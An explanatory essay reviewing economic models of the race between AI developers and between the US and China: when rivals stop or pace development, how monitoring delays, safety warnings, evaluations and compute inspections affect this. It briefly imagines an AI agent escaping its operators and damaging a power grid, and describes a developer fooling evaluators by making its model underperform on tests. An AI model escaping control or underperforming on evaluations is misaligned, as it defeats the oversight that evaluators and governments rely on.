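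### Stopping when the rival may not notice

A developer may care less about how capable its rival is than about whether the rival would stop if the developer did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how far two firms would go without such an agreement.

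In the model, each firm improves its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, and it cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading technology advances, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped, and each firm keeps earning from what it has already built.

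If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if it expected its rival to stay exactly where it was. Rational firms with perfect information therefore go no further than a firm that always makes this crude forecast, which is a static expectation about the rival's capability. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and then want to stop too.

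The limit may still be dangerous. In one example, firms whose market shares don't depend on who is ahead stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3 per unit of time. Firms that compete for market share continue until it is between 0.43 and 0.8.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, so until then it can't tell whether the rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

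How long a delay can sustain the race depends on what the firms stand to lose. In another example, the disaster rate is 1, so disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the race continues. For every unit of current profit, a firm can expect 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. With a delay of exactly 15, news of a stop would reach the rival before the disaster only one time in 16, but stopping first is still just worth it because the firms have so much to lose.

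With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gains ground before it learns that its rival has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give way even though waiting harms both. The firms still overshoot the limit, but as the delay shrinks, they overshoot by roughly proportionally less.

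### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

The results get worse when each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational. Rational firms can then stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date.

Faster news about rivals makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep, because a firm can continue past the date until it sees that its rival has stopped, and lose little by waiting. If both firms reason like this, neither stops.

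The table gives the trust that each way of stopping requires, using the formulas and values of Fudenberg and Koh's example.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Trust needed to stop first | Trust needed to keep an agreed date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 8% |
| 2 | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 48% |

Two firms that each give the other a 10 per cent chance of being rational can stop on an agreed date if the monitoring delay is 2 or 3. If the delay falls to 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it falls further, to 0.4, they can stop again, because stopping first has become worth the risk. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm that takes a large improvement to undo. The firms need little trust in this example because racing is so dangerous, and they would need more if the risk were smaller.

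### Progress that stays hidden until release

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, analyses when firms would do this out of self-interest. In its model, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only while the best technology is ahead of safety research. Firms that race go at full speed, while firms that pace advance together at the speed of safety research.

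In an example with invented values, safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 1 a year, while its rival's progress shrinks them at a rate of 0.8. Profits therefore grow at 0.2 a year if both firms race and at 0.1 if both pace. If the disaster rate is below 0.1, the extra growth outweighs the risk, and pacing cannot last. If it is above 0.5, a firm would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that keeps racing, so racing forever is not an equilibrium. Between those rates, both racing and pacing are possible.

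The firm's beliefs about its rival matter most in this middle range. In one of the paper's worked cases, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. It gains if both then pace, but if the rival keeps racing, it ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed down.

Now suppose each firm can see what the other has built only when the other releases it. A firm that breaks the common pace can race undetected for the whole lag between building a model and releasing it. With a lag of one year and the values above, it would be half a unit of capability ahead before its rival could respond, and it could keep that lead by continuing to race. Only the rival's threat to race in reply deters it, and a longer lag weakens that threat. The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last.

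| Disaster rate per year while technology is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Pacing cannot last at any lag |
| 0.11 | 6 weeks |
| 0.15 | 7 months |
| 0.2 | 14 months |
| 0.3 | 2.5 years |
| 0.4 | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 or more | Any lag |

With these values, a lag of four to six months would rule out pacing at a disaster rate of 0.11 but not at 0.15. The lag between Anthropic's products and its best model was about that long in November 2026. Nobody knows the real values, so the comparison shows only that lags of this size can matter.

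The economists suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as METR has done, could report on unreleased models and shorten the lag. A shorter lag would make pacing possible in more cases but would not ensure it, because two firms that both expect a race will race at any lag.

### Warnings that tip off a rival

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this episode because a warning about a dangerous capability also lets competitors know that someone has built a model with it.

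In Ding's model, one laboratory may find verifiable evidence of a danger. If it publishes a warning, defenders act and the risk of an accident falls. Its rival then decides whether to speed up, which would raise the risk again. The laboratory does not disclose how advanced it is in the warning, but advanced laboratories find such dangers more often. An advanced laboratory also loses more if its rival speeds up, so it is more likely to keep quiet.

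In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worthwhile for the rival only if it thinks the sender is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. The table compares a small reward for publishing warnings, a large reward, and the small reward plus a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but is hidden from the rival. The reporting rates are for laboratories that have found a danger.

| | Small reward | Large reward | Small reward and confidential channel |
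|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report it | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report it | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the sender of a public warning is advanced | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The larger reward produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival speed up every time, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn. An observer who studied only the published warnings would hardly notice, because the share from advanced laboratories stays almost the same.

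The confidential channel works much better. Advanced laboratories that fear being chased by a rival can use it, so the rival has less influence over whether they report. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident when laboratories get no outside reward for them. A laboratory that bears the accident risk itself will then warn only if the defenders' work lowers that risk more than the rival's haste raises it. But if Altman was right that warnings attract customers, a laboratory might publish some that make everyone less safe.

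It is unclear how strongly developers respond to such signals. Public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But Ding cites OpenAI's own account that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### Three ways to inform rivals

Under shared evaluations, an outside body would test every developer's models, including unreleased ones, and give all the developers the results. An independent measurement can correct a mistake that better reasoning cannot, as the Corona satellite photographs did in 1961.

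One problem is bluffing. In the illustration above, both teams would gain if the gap looked wider than it is. A laggard that convinces the leader it is 0.8 behind, when it is only 0.4 behind, can expect almost 0.6 instead of 0.1. It could do this by making its model perform badly on the tests. If the laggard believed the gap was 0.6, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.75 without being undercut. Evaluators who can see how a company trains and uses its models are harder to fool than those who see only the finished product.

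The other problem is that an honest test may reveal a close race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence, cites a finding that a moratorium is stable in more cases when the sides are less certain of their relative capability. In the laboratory game, too, players who could not see each other's arsenals struck far less often. Evaluators could avoid some of this harm by reporting whether a developer has kept to an agreed limit without giving its score, since firms in the models of stopping and pacing need to know what their rival is doing but not exactly how far ahead it is.

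Disclosing internal capabilities goes further, because developers would report progress as they make it, but it risks giving secrets away. Even a test score alone can reveal that a line of research is worth pursuing, as OpenAI's release of o1 probably did.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to slow down could look like one. Exchanging confidential plans can also count as evidence of such an agreement. Companies could reduce this risk by reporting to a government agency instead of to one another. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites some critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. The United States and China don't face this legal problem with each other, but no agency has authority over both.

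Verifying computing power means checking how many chips a developer has and whether it is using them for a large training run. Chips and data centres are physical, so they are harder to hide than software. But inspections could reveal where the data centres are and what else runs on them.

Computing power is also an unreliable guide to capability, as outsiders found when they overestimated how much Anthropic used. If a developer keeps to a fixed limit but each year halves the computing power it needs for the same result, after three years it has eight times the effective computing power. A rival that assumed constant computing power meant constant capability would badly underestimate the developer. Inspections are better suited to confirming that nobody is doing a large training run during a pause.

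### The line between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council called it "AI", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The names differ because President Trump dislikes the word AI, but a reader who took the American name literally could think the two countries had agreed to discuss something much narrower.

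The U.S.-China dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit itself ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

An incident line can help when an accident looks like an attack. If an AI agent that escaped its operators' control damaged another country's power grid, the government responsible could quickly explain what had happened. Its explanation alone would prove little, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The line will be much more useful if each side can send evidence that the other can check, such as the system's records.

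This channel sends information directly to the rival, unlike Ding's confidential one. In Ding's example, a warning raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the sender is advanced from 22 to 60 per cent. A government that reported a serious accident with a powerful system would also reveal that it had such a system, so it might prefer to stay silent.

The offer to talk was also a signal. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If officials in Beijing believed this, the offer would have encouraged them to think they were winning the race, even though it was meant to make the race less dangerous.

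### Wrong beliefs or bad incentives

Whether any of these remedies would help depends on why the rivals are racing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that can each hold back or speed up. The country that gets AGI first receives the larger payoff. If either speeds up, the extra danger lowers both payoffs by c.

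Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back while its rival speeds up has a 25 per cent chance of being first. The table shows a country's expected payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, c = 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Speed up, c = 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Hold back, c = 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Speed up, c = 10 | 70 | 50 |

With a cost of 30, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than one third likely to speed up. A government that extrapolates from its rival's recent growth might put the chance at one half and speed up. If the true chance is one tenth, accurate information would lead it to hold back instead, leaving both countries better off.

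With a cost of 10, speeding up is better whatever the rival does, so knowing the rival's intentions perfectly would make no difference. Abraham and colleagues find that countries can still hold back if they face the choice repeatedly, care enough about the future, and each threaten to speed up permanently if the other does. Monitoring is necessary here too, because neither can punish a move it can't see, but monitoring works only together with the threat.

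In this example, one situation turns into the other when the danger reaches 20. Evidence that convinced both countries that the danger was 30 rather than 10 would therefore do more to make the race safer than any information about who was ahead. Evaluators could focus on how dangerous the systems are and publish their findings without revealing the rivals' relative positions.

When mistaken beliefs about rivals are the problem, the information that would help depends on the mistake. A forecaster that updates slowly needs recent measurements, and one with biased signals needs an independent source. Neither would do much for a forecaster that projects a trend too far, because it may already know its rival's present capability exactly. It needs to know what the rival can do next, for example how many chips it has ordered and when its data centres will open. Counting computing power is more useful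 for predicting what a rival can do next than for judging who leads today.

When a race is caused by incentives, slightly better information about rivals can make it worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, two distrustful firms lost their only way of stopping when monitoring became somewhat faster. Governments that plan to inspect each other's data centres would do well to agree beforehand on what each will do if an inspection fails.
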